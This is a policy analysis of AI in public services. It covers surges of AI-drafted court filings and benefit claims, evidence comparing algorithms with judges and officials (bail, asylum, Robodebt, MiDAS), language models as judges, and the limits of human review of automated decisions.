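*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI, that seriously strains a public service. To look for examples, the researchers had a language model search across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from health to freedom of information, and it named 2,288 services. Further rounds of automated web searches filled in the details, and one researcher reviewed every case the software proposed to keep or drop.

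Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if AI could plausibly have made applying easier, demand had visibly changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly linked the change to AI. That left 84 potential cases in 11 countries. Officials made the link in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Only 25 cases have figures for several years, and some of the charted series were already rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

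They argue that so many sources in so many countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news stories, and AI is a convenient explanation for an agency that wants more staff or permission to charge fees. The search was also specifically for services that AI might be flooding. The dataset is good evidence that officials in many places are seeing AI-written requests, but it can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and its compilers don't claim it can.

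In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort, then submitted it by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents that work through government websites on their own, as Loosemore's might have done. If such agents spread, applying will take even less effort.

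The paper also offers a matrix for judging how exposed a service is to a surge in requests. A surge is more likely if capable AI is cheap, the service accepts free text online, applying used to be hard, and successful applicants gain a lot. It does more damage if the office has little spare capacity, the law requires a full answer to every request, or the budget assumes that many eligible people won't claim. Court claims and tax returns score badly on most of these. The matrix rests largely on theory and on earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested its predictions.

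### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. In 2025 ordinary suits rose 10 per cent to more than 263,500, and urgent applications, which ask for a provisional ruling within weeks, rose 47 per cent to almost 40,000, according to WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*.

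Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55 per cent rise in "caseload" at some of these courts. The judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung gives the same percentage for North Rhine-Westphalia in *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), but only for urgent applications. Total filings rose much less. At Duisburg, one of the state's eight social courts, urgent applications rose by 53 per cent and all filings by 13 per cent, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

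The flood looks smaller still over the long run. Duisburg received 10,850 cases in 2025, fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2021. Even urgent applications about basic income support, a category at the centre of the alarm, numbered 728, compared with 1,273 in 2016. But the court had lost judges as its caseload fell, which left it little room to handle a return in demand. It received 10 per cent fewer cases than in 2020 but slightly more per judge, 369 instead of 362.

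The timing suggests that AI's arrival alone wasn't enough to cause Duisburg's surge, which began in the second half of 2025, well over two years after the release of ChatGPT. The court attributes the surge largely to AI because so many applicants had no lawyer and submitted long texts citing judgments that don't exist. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) attributes the rise in filings in the state of Hesse to the cost of living and predicts that benefit reforms will add more. It mentions AI mainly as the reason each case takes more work.

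The rise in social court cases accelerated in 2026. Hesse's social courts received 46 per cent more cases in the first quarter than a year earlier, and an increase of that size over the full year would bring the number back above its 2020 level. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications more than doubled in the first half of the year, from 1,495 to 3,083. Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026) reports that the vice-president of the state's higher social court attributes most of the increase to AI.

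Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so the delay falls on ordinary suits. In Hesse in 2025, urgent cases took 1.2 months on average, down from 1.5, while ordinary suits took 20.7 months, up from 20. Duisburg shortened its ordinary suits from 14.8 months to 13.65 in the same year, so longer waits were not inevitable, at least before the much larger increases of 2026.

### People without lawyers in American courts

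The best statistics come from the US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in which at least one side had no lawyer. There were about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022, with little change even in the financial crisis. The number then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. In nearly all the extra cases, the side without a lawyer was the one suing.

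The increase follows the pattern one would expect if AI caused it. It came in types of case that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints, and hardly at all in patent disputes or securities fraud. All but six states exceeded their previous record. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

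They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to growing consumer debt as a possible cause, and notes that pro se filings also went up around the Great Recession. But they rose by nearly 13 per cent over six years then, and this time they reached about 79 per cent above the old average within three, so debt alone is a poor explanation for the recent jump.

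So far the courts have kept up. Cases take as long as before, even though a case without a lawyer now generates 23 docket entries (motions, replies, orders and the like) in its first six months, up from 17. Cases with lawyers on both sides have become busier too, which suggests that lawyers are also using AI.

Easier drafting does not seem to have attracted mainly hopeless cases, because people without lawyers are not doing worse. Among their cases that ended within six months, the share that settled rose slightly, from about 20 to 23 per cent, while outright wins remained below 1 per cent. The number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, so hundreds more people each quarter are getting some kind of agreement, though a settlement can be worth very little.

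### Appeals, information requests, grants and objections

There is less evidence about other services. Loosemore writes that British benefit appeals have risen by over 60 per cent since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared. Measuring from 2022 exaggerates AI's likely effect, because appeals had fallen steeply during the pandemic and part of the rise is probably a return to the higher levels of the late 2010s.

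The Australian government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it proposed bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Federal agencies had received more requests in 2019–20 than in any of the next four years, so here too, whether requests rose depends on the comparison year. The government also had an interest in blaming AI, since opponents were calling its plan an attack on transparency.

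More grant applications can't produce more awards unless the budget grows. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, limited each researcher to six applications a year. It had found that some were submitting more than 40 in a single round, possibly with AI's help. The cap is easy to enforce because the agency knows who every applicant is, and it doesn't depend on detecting which proposals AI wrote. But it doesn't stop researchers from each submitting six polished proposals with little substance.

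AI can also help people slow others down. In Britain, a service called Objector sells AI-drafted objections to planning applications for about £45. A hundred letters making the same point carry no more legal weight than one, but many councils send an application to a committee once enough people object, and it then has to wait for a meeting. The hearing stage could therefore use up the months that AI saved on the invented building permit's paperwork. Some objections will be right, though, and AI may allow a neighbour who can't afford a planning consultant to explain why for the first time.

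Brazilian courts have used AI for years to sort cases, and since December 2024 the Supreme Court has had a generative tool that drafts summaries and reports. Lawyers use similar tools to write petitions. The courts received about 39 million new cases in 2024 and closed about 45 million, so the backlog shrank. AI may have contributed, but that year the national judicial council also told judges to close dormant tax-collection suits worth less than 10,000 reais, and a rule like that can close more cases than faster reading can.

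### Fees, page limits and automatic payments

Governments can reduce the number of applications or increase their capacity to process them. Schmitz and colleagues find that fees, identity checks and similar barriers are the fastest response, since an office can often introduce them within weeks. These barriers have worked in earlier surges, but they deter poorer and less confident people most, and they don't make a long application shorter. Some will also stop working as AI improves, as happened with the picture puzzles that websites once used to keep software out.

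In November 2026 Germany's state justice ministers discussed a €15 fee that the presidents of the higher social courts had demanded for each urgent application. taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden* reports that the ministers could not agree and that a working group is to make proposals by February. The welfare association VdK objects that access to the law must not depend on money, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026).

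A fee is also a crude way to remove bad claims. Someone who weighs only the money won't file if the chance of winning times the amount at stake is less than the fee. A €15 fee would therefore stop a claimant with a 90 per cent chance of winning €12 (worth €10.80 on average), but not one with a 1 per cent chance of winning €3,000 (worth €30). Refunding the fee to winners would make the first claim worth filing, but it wouldn't stop the second. The American surge happened in courts that charge $405 to file, although people with very low incomes can ask for a waiver.

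A limit on length seems better suited to the German problem. Anna Gallina, Hamburg's justice minister, told the press that courts now receive 80-page applications where one or two pages would have been enough. In *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, Bindra reports that Holger Lange of the VdK suggests capping the length at a few pages, as the European Court of Human Rights does. A cap would cost poor claimants nothing, and they could still use AI. It would need exceptions for complicated cases, and it wouldn't reduce the number of claims.

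Courts could also use AI to shorten the submissions that AI has made longer. Hesse's higher social court wants software that reduces long submissions to the essential facts and checks that the judgments they cite exist. Checking citations is fairly safe, but summarizing is riskier because, as Gallina says, the AI-written texts are not all nonsense, and a summary could leave out the one good argument in a long submission.

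Some of this new demand is welcome, because many of the people turning to chatbots could get no other help. In an interview with taz, *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*, Christine Fuchsloch, the president of Germany's Federal Social Court, calls easier access through AI an opportunity and a success as well as a problem. She says some claimants get more money or avoid a cut, though clearly not the majority. One claimant had asked 25 lawyers for help, and all had refused. According to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag (2026), Germany has about 1,619 specialist social-law lawyers, compared with 11,314 for employment law.

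When people are entitled to a benefit, the office may not need an application. Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance automatically after most births, because the tax office can see from official records that a child has been born. This leaves officials with almost nothing to read. Automatic payment works only for facts the state already holds, so it can't settle whether someone's back pain prevents them from working. Schmitz and colleagues add that redesigning a service in this way often needs new laws and can take years, so a government that waits until applications surge will probably charge fees instead.

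### When the race settles

Demand for an ordinary entitlement is limited by the number of people who qualify. If 100,000 families qualify for an allowance and 80,000 claim it, AI can add at most 20,000 legitimate claims. The office then needs enough capacity to clear a temporary backlog, but the strain on the budget lasts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, plans its spending around past take-up. If everyone eligible claimed, the government would have to find more money or cut what each person receives, a political choice that low take-up has let it avoid.

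Competitions for a fixed number of awards have no natural limit on proposals. A researcher who sends twice as many improves her chances only until her rivals do the same. Then everyone has the same odds as before, and reviewers have twice as much to read. No one gains by cutting back alone, so the number of proposals keeps growing until the funder caps it or draws lots among those that pass a basic check.

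Waiting can also limit demand, because some people won't bother to apply if the answer will take a year. When an office gets faster, it attracts these people back, much as a wider road attracts drivers. AI also weakens the deterrent, since an agent can monitor a case for months so that the applicant doesn't have to. But the applicant still receives the money late, so long waits will continue to deter people who need a quick answer more than those who are just trying their luck.

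The race is least likely to settle where losing costs nothing, people can try again, and a human has to read everything they send. Fuchsloch describes claimants who lose, get angry with the court instead of the chatbot, and ask the chatbot what to do next, so it writes another submission. More capable AI might break this cycle by telling claimants when they have no case, as a good lawyer would at the first meeting. But they would have to believe it, and a claimant who doesn't like the answer can ask a different chatbot.

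## Whether machines decide cases better than officials

People can rarely choose which official decides their case, and in American immigration courts the judge can matter as much as the facts. In the early 2000s, a Colombian who asked for asylum in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. Software that did no better than the average judge would at least give the same answer to applicants with the same facts.

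### Bias and noise

Miami's judges now differ less. From 2019 to 2024 the strictest of the court's 34 judges refused 97.5 per cent of applicants and the most lenient refused 68.5 per cent, according to *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), a report by TRAC, a non-profit that analyses American government records. The most lenient judge therefore still granted claims about twelve times as often as the strictest. Judges differ far more in other courts, such as San Francisco's, where one granted 97.1 per cent of claims and another granted 4.8 per cent, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025).

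Differences between cities could reflect different applicants, since people from one country often settle near each other. But the government says it assigns cases at random within each court, so judges in the same court who have each decided at least 100 cases should have seen a similar mix. Some judges now handle specialised lists of cases, which may explain part of the spread but is unlikely to explain all 92 percentage points. TRAC adds that a campaign to make immigration judges more consistent once seemed to work, but the gains faded when attention moved elsewhere. In other administrative courts, pressure to decide faster has made judges less consistent, a harm that figures on waiting times don't include.

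The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two kinds of error in such decisions. Bias is the average error, and noise is the unwanted variation between people who should be giving the same answer. In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he gives the equation that connects them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right compensation for an injury is £10,000, and a tribunal's judges award £7,000 and £13,000 equally often. Their average is correct, so they have no bias, but their noise is £3,000. A program that always awards £8,000 has no noise and a bias of £2,000. The mean squared error is 9 million for the judges and 4 million for the program, so the program is more accurate. But it underpays every claimant, which saves the agency money and gives it little reason to look for the mistake.

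An organisation can measure noise by giving the same file to several staff, even if it doesn't know the right answer. Kahneman describes an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters, who price its policies, to differ by about 10 per cent, but they differed by 55 per cent.

Rules can reduce noise without software. American sentencing guidelines, which date from a 1984 law, narrowed the differences between judges' sentences. After the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005, the noise returned to roughly its old level. Kahneman says the judges were happier, because they believe their own sense of justice should determine the sentence.

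Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, though they can perpetuate discrimination if their data or the outcome they predict reflects it. The claim about noise is true of a fixed formula but less true of language models, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions. An agency can turn off most of this randomness, but two applicants who describe the same facts in different words may still get different answers.

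### The bail study

Bail decisions are easier to check than asylum decisions, where nobody usually finds out whether the judge was right. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two economists who study algorithms in criminal justice, write that these judges, too, differ greatly in how they treat the same type of defendant.

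Both economists worked on the best-known test of whether software predicts better, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It used the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. The program learned from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, but not their race. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers tested it on cases they had not used to train it.

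In the simulation, following the program's ranking would have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law required judges to consider, but violent crime also fell in the simulation. The program could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

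The selective-labels problem makes it hard to compare machines with officials. If a judge jails a man, nobody can learn whether he would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the people whose outcomes are known are therefore not a random sample. Suppose two young men have identical records, and the judge releases only the one whose family has come to court to support him. If men like him behave well, a program trained on their outcomes would rate anyone with such a record as safe and release the other man too. But the judge may have been right to jail that man because he lacked family support, which the data doesn't record.

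Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same lottery that makes the system unfair. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 that the program rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. Everyone in the remaining 80 and in the strict judge's 80 was actually released, so the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court without guessing what a jailed person would have done.

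The software clearly did better than the judges on this test. Using it, the strictest judges could have achieved a 75.8 per cent larger reduction in crime while jailing the same number of people, or the same reduction while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many, according to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023).

The test can only add people to the lenient judges' jail list. To calculate the headline figures of 24.7 and 41.9 per cent, the researchers also had to simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, and they assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Those figures are therefore less certain than the finding that the program ranks defendants better than judges do.

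Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants, releasing nearly half of the 1 per cent whom the program rated most dangerous. The Blog of the APA attributes this to "Current Offense Bias", the tendency to give too much weight to the latest charge. For example, a judge may release a man who has missed five court dates because his latest charge is only for having a stolen bicycle.

### What happened when judges saw the scores

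The simulation assumes someone follows the program's ranking. In practice, courts have given judges a risk score and let them decide. Kentucky made such scores mandatory in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the effect in more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little, and the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky's judges were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation when a defendant with a moderate score was Black.

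In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the score in a random selection of cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that it had little effect on the judge's decisions. In a later analysis of the experiment, Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others found that the score did not make the decisions more accurate. They also estimated that the score alone, or a language model reading the case information, would have done worse than the judge.

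*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, is much more favourable to software. In the bail decisions it examined, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most would have done as well by choosing which cases to overrule at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. An ideal system would let only those judges overrule the algorithm, but a court would have to identify them and explain to the other judges why they could not do the same.

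These results probably differ partly because the software varies in quality. The New York program learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases. Dane County's score is a points system based on nine facts, such as age and previous missed court dates. The commercial tool COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it about more than a million defendants. Yet *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Officials who buy an algorithm because of the New York result may get a much weaker one.

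### Robodebt

Judges use bail scores as advice. Some governments have gone further and used software to accuse people of owing money, with disastrous results in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. All three systems were older and much simpler than today's language models. In Rystrøm and colleagues' typology, the Australian and Michigan systems count as hand-coded because programmers wrote their rules, while the Dutch system learned its rules from data.

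Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, went into full operation in 2016. It compared the income people reported to the benefits agency every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she is claiming. The system divides her A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to owe A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

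When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

The software did its arithmetic correctly, so the harm came from the rule it applied. Officials had long compared the two sets of records, but they had usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and had asked employers for details. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Removing staff from the process also let the agency send as many demands in a week as it had previously sent in a year. Both changes were meant to save money. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, so the department would have learned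 nothing new from a more capable program that identified the problem.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed help with childcare costs as fraudsters. From 2013 it chose which claims its staff should examine using a risk model whose inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority later ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many of them from ethnic minorities, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

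The scandal ruined parents because officials read the law as requiring repayment of the whole benefit if any part of a parent's paperwork was wrong. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €100 of her own share could owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Rystrøm and colleagues give an opaque risk model too much of the blame when they say it "likely caused" the scandal. The model affected who came under suspicion, which is serious, but the wrongful accusations began before it existed.

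A fair model would have spread the same penalties more evenly, but families would still have lost their homes over minor errors. The policy of hunting for fraud after earlier scandals also discouraged officials from giving parents the benefit of the doubt. Unlike in Australia, staff reviewed the cases, but the rule they applied left almost no room for leniency.

### Michigan's fraud detector

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS while cutting hundreds of jobs. The program looked for differences between what claimants and their former employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take the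 money from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided on its own and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. It also reviewed cases in which staff had taken some part, and about 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that human involvement greatly reduced errors and still left a very high error rate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may be one reason the rate remained so high.

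Michigan is the clearest case of harm from removing staff, because they could have cleared up many of the discrepancies by phoning claimants. The rule was also absurd, because it treated silence as evidence of lying. Better AI would have helped more here than in the other two cases. A language model could have determined from the employer's explanation that the dates didn't match because a claimant had received her last pay cheque late.

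### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried to learn from the national scandal when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city chose a type of model whose workings experts could inspect, left out nationality, consulted outside specialists and tested the results for discrimination. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted it. MIT Technology Review and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports reported in 2025 that the bias reversed when the city tried the model on real applications, and it wrongly flagged more Dutch citizens and women. The model was also no better than the staff at finding claims that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

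Smart Check was a narrow model with limited local data, so its performance is weak evidence about advanced AI. But Amsterdam was able to cancel it with little harm because the city ran a pilot and compared the model with its own staff. Michigan, by contrast, learned its system's error rate only after two years of accusing people.

### Language models as judges

Language models can read a whole case file and write reasons, which none of these earlier systems could do. In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war-crimes case that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether an earlier ruling supported him. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to the earlier ruling. GPT-4o tended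 to follow the ruling and was little affected by sympathy, as law students had been. Posner and Saran had little success in persuading it to decide more like the judges.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a simpler dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5, a later model, gave the legally correct answer every time, whereas federal judges had done so in about half of their cases.

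That is an impressive result for a task in which only following the law matters. The researchers wrote the case to have a correct answer and settled the facts in advance, whereas much of the work in a real trial is deciding whom to believe. The judges may also have tried less hard in an exercise than they would with a real plaintiff. Still, processing routine benefit claims is much more like deciding the car accident case than the war-crimes appeal, and a decision-maker who ignores whether the applicant is likeable sounds like an improvement for that job.

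There is much less evidence from real offices. In 2025 Britain's Home Office published the results of a pilot in which a language model summarised asylum interviews for the staff who decide the claims. It saved 23 minutes per case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. These figures don't measure how often a bad summary leads to a wrong refusal, which an applicant would want to know.

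New York City's MyCity chatbot was supposed to help business owners follow the law, but it told some of them that they could take a share of their workers' tips, which was illegal. Rystrøm and colleagues use the chatbot to illustrate the risk of relying on a model's general ability without thoroughly testing the model on the job it will do.

Few if any governments appear to have published how often appeals overturn decisions made by a language model. Such a figure could understate errors because it would leave out people who feel unable to appeal. A referee who signs whatever the software drafts will also report very few disagreements.

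### Why existing tests don't settle it

AI developers usually measure their systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* whether any of these would help an agency decide if an AI agent was fit for the agency's work. They wanted a benchmark to consist of realistic public-sector tasks, linked as they would be in an office, and to report both the cost of running the agent and whether it treats different groups fairly.

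A search of more than 1,300 papers found no benchmark that met every requirement. Only 1.9 per cent of the benchmarks reported anything about fairness, 20.7 per cent reported costs, and only one reported both. Eight tested linked steps in work specific to the public sector, such as running a court or managing logistics.

The requirement to link the steps addresses a common criticism in studies of the Dutch and Michigan failures, that the agencies concentrated on the decision and neglected what came before and after it. A benchmark that checked only whether MiDAS had spotted a discrepancy would have missed the questionnaires that nobody read.

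A language model did most of the sorting in this survey, and the researchers argue that its mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a complete benchmark, because it generally accepted more than the human experts who checked a sample. That was true when judging whether tasks were realistic, but on whether they were relevant to the public sector, the model accepted about 15 per cent of the sample and the humans nearly 24 per cent, so it may have thrown out some relevant ones. The shortage of fairness measurements is too large for this to explain. Without a complete benchmark, it remains unknown whether the agents would do the work well or badly.

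An agency could test an AI system against its own officials by running one of Kahneman's noise audits on closed cases. Several officials and the AI would decide the same files without seeing each other's answers. Experienced reviewers could then examine the disagreements without knowing which answers came from the AI. This would take a few weeks of staff time and would also measure the officials' error rate, which few agencies know.

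### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose such a test finds that officials and the AI each get 5 per cent of cases wrong. In 10,000 cases, both will make about 500 mistakes on average, but the AI will repeat its mistakes in similar cases, so its total is much harder to predict. If ρ measures how strongly a mistake in one case goes with a mistake in another, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

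√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of cases and p is the error rate. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 22, so the total will nearly always be between 430 and 570. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 690. Most versions of the system would then make fewer than 500 mistakes, but an occasional version would make thousands.

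Correlated mistakes also weaken appeals. If two officials each get 5 per cent of cases wrong independently, both will be wrong in only 0.25 per cent. If a copy of the same AI decided the appeal, it would repeat nearly all of the original mistakes. Another company's model would probably repeat some, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

On the other hand, a shared mistake is easier to correct. After the courts rejected Robodebt's averaging, the government could identify the people it had wrongly billed and repay them. Nobody could do the same for every asylum seeker who happened to get a strict judge. Shared mistakes are therefore most dangerous when nobody is looking for them or when the agency profits from them, as the Australian government did at first.

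People also change their behaviour once they know how a system decides. Defendants in the bail study didn't know that an algorithm would ever assess them. If a score depended heavily on the current charge, police who wanted someone in jail could choose a more serious one. An applicant's AI agent could try a thousand versions of a hardship letter on a similar model and send the most successful. Human officials are harder to game this way, because a story that works on one may fail with the next. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that some systems change their decision after a tiny change in the input, which rewards people who know what to change. An error rate measured before people adapt may therefore underestimate the rate a year later.

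In other cases people don't agree on what counts as an error. Kahneman uses "noise" only for variation that an organisation doesn't want, and he wouldn't want all film critics to give the same review. Asylum law sets a standard, but applying it means deciding how much danger is enough and how much proof to demand from someone who fled without documents.

Officials' decisions can change sharply within a few years. American immigration judges granted over half of asylum claims earlier in Joe Biden's presidency but only 5.5 per cent in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The Trump administration had replaced much of the bench, but of 130 judges who decided cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026, three quarters also refused a larger share at the end than at the start. Policies and the mix of applicants changed too,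 so these judges weren't necessarily deciding identical cases differently.

An AI trained on decisions from 2022 would grant asylum to many people whom an AI trained on decisions from 2026 would refuse. Each could match 99 per cent of the judges' decisions from its year, and each would apply the same standard in San Francisco and Miami. Somebody would have to choose which years to train an AI on, and that choice would affect the outcome of more cases than any judge has decided.

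## Whether human oversight works

Governments that let AI decide cases usually promise that a person will check its work. Full human oversight requires that person to have the information, time and authority to check, change or stop the AI's decisions. But checking every decision properly brings back the bottleneck that the agency bought the AI to remove, and a quick check may provide no real oversight.

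### The cost of checking 10,000 decisions

Suppose a benefits agency's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day. A reviewer who takes five minutes to compare a decision with the file, and does this for six hours a day, can check 72 decisions a day.

| Type of review | Files a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, five minutes each | 10,000 | 139 |
| Every decision, 30 seconds each | 10,000 | 14 |
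| A random 2 per cent, five minutes each | 200 | 3 |

Full review may still save a lot of labor. If officials used to spend an hour on each case, the agency needed 1,667 of them, so 139 reviewers are a twelvefold reduction. But better AI can't reduce the number further as long as people fully review every case. An agency that wants more savings will be tempted by the 30-second review, which is long enough to read the decision but not the file behind it.

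Sampling is much cheaper, but it finds rare faults slowly. If a fault affects one case in a thousand, it produces about ten wrong decisions a day. The chance that 200 random files include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The chance that reviewers have caught at least one error rises to 63 per cent after five working days and 95 per cent after 15, by which time about 150 people have received a wrong decision. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, reaching 95 per cent takes 30 days, and about 300 people receive a wrong decision. Common faults are easier to catch. Michigan's fraud system was wrong in 93 per cent of the cases it decided alone, so anyone who had reread a handful of files would probably have noticed.

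Reviewers are more likely to find errors if they know which group of applicants to check. If all ten errors are among 500 self-employed applicants, and the reviewers take their 200 files from that group, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the errors on the first day.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

These sums depend on a careful reader usually recognising a wrong decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents with the research on how people use algorithms. It concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require, because they tend to follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Part of the problem is that agencies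 buy software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than the original job.

An experiment with mammograms shows how strong automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Hardly any hospital would knowingly buy a system that was wrong so often, but the radiologists didn't know how high the error rate was.

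A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also found that AI advice influences people less when they are experienced and more when they are under time pressure. The 30-second review therefore makes reviewers more dependent on the AI, as well as giving them less information to judge from.

People also ignore good advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. The 31 who worked without help answered 49 per cent correctly. The other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent. When the chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time, caseworkers averaged 76 per cent, but they would have scored 20 points higher by copying every answer.

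The chatbot's wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, where they cut it by two thirds. Caseworkers who could have answered correctly on their own followed the wrong suggestions instead. The experiment used a test instead of real clients, and 37 per cent of participants failed a check of whether they were paying attention. Gosciak and colleagues kept those participants in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

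Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 in which participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those who thought the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who thought it came from a human expert. This is consistent with the mammogram result, because people may trust both algorithms and human experts too much.

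Their second experiment, with 904 people, found the same. It also found that participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. It means human review could make a fair system unfair, if reviewers override harsh scores for some applicants but not others. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

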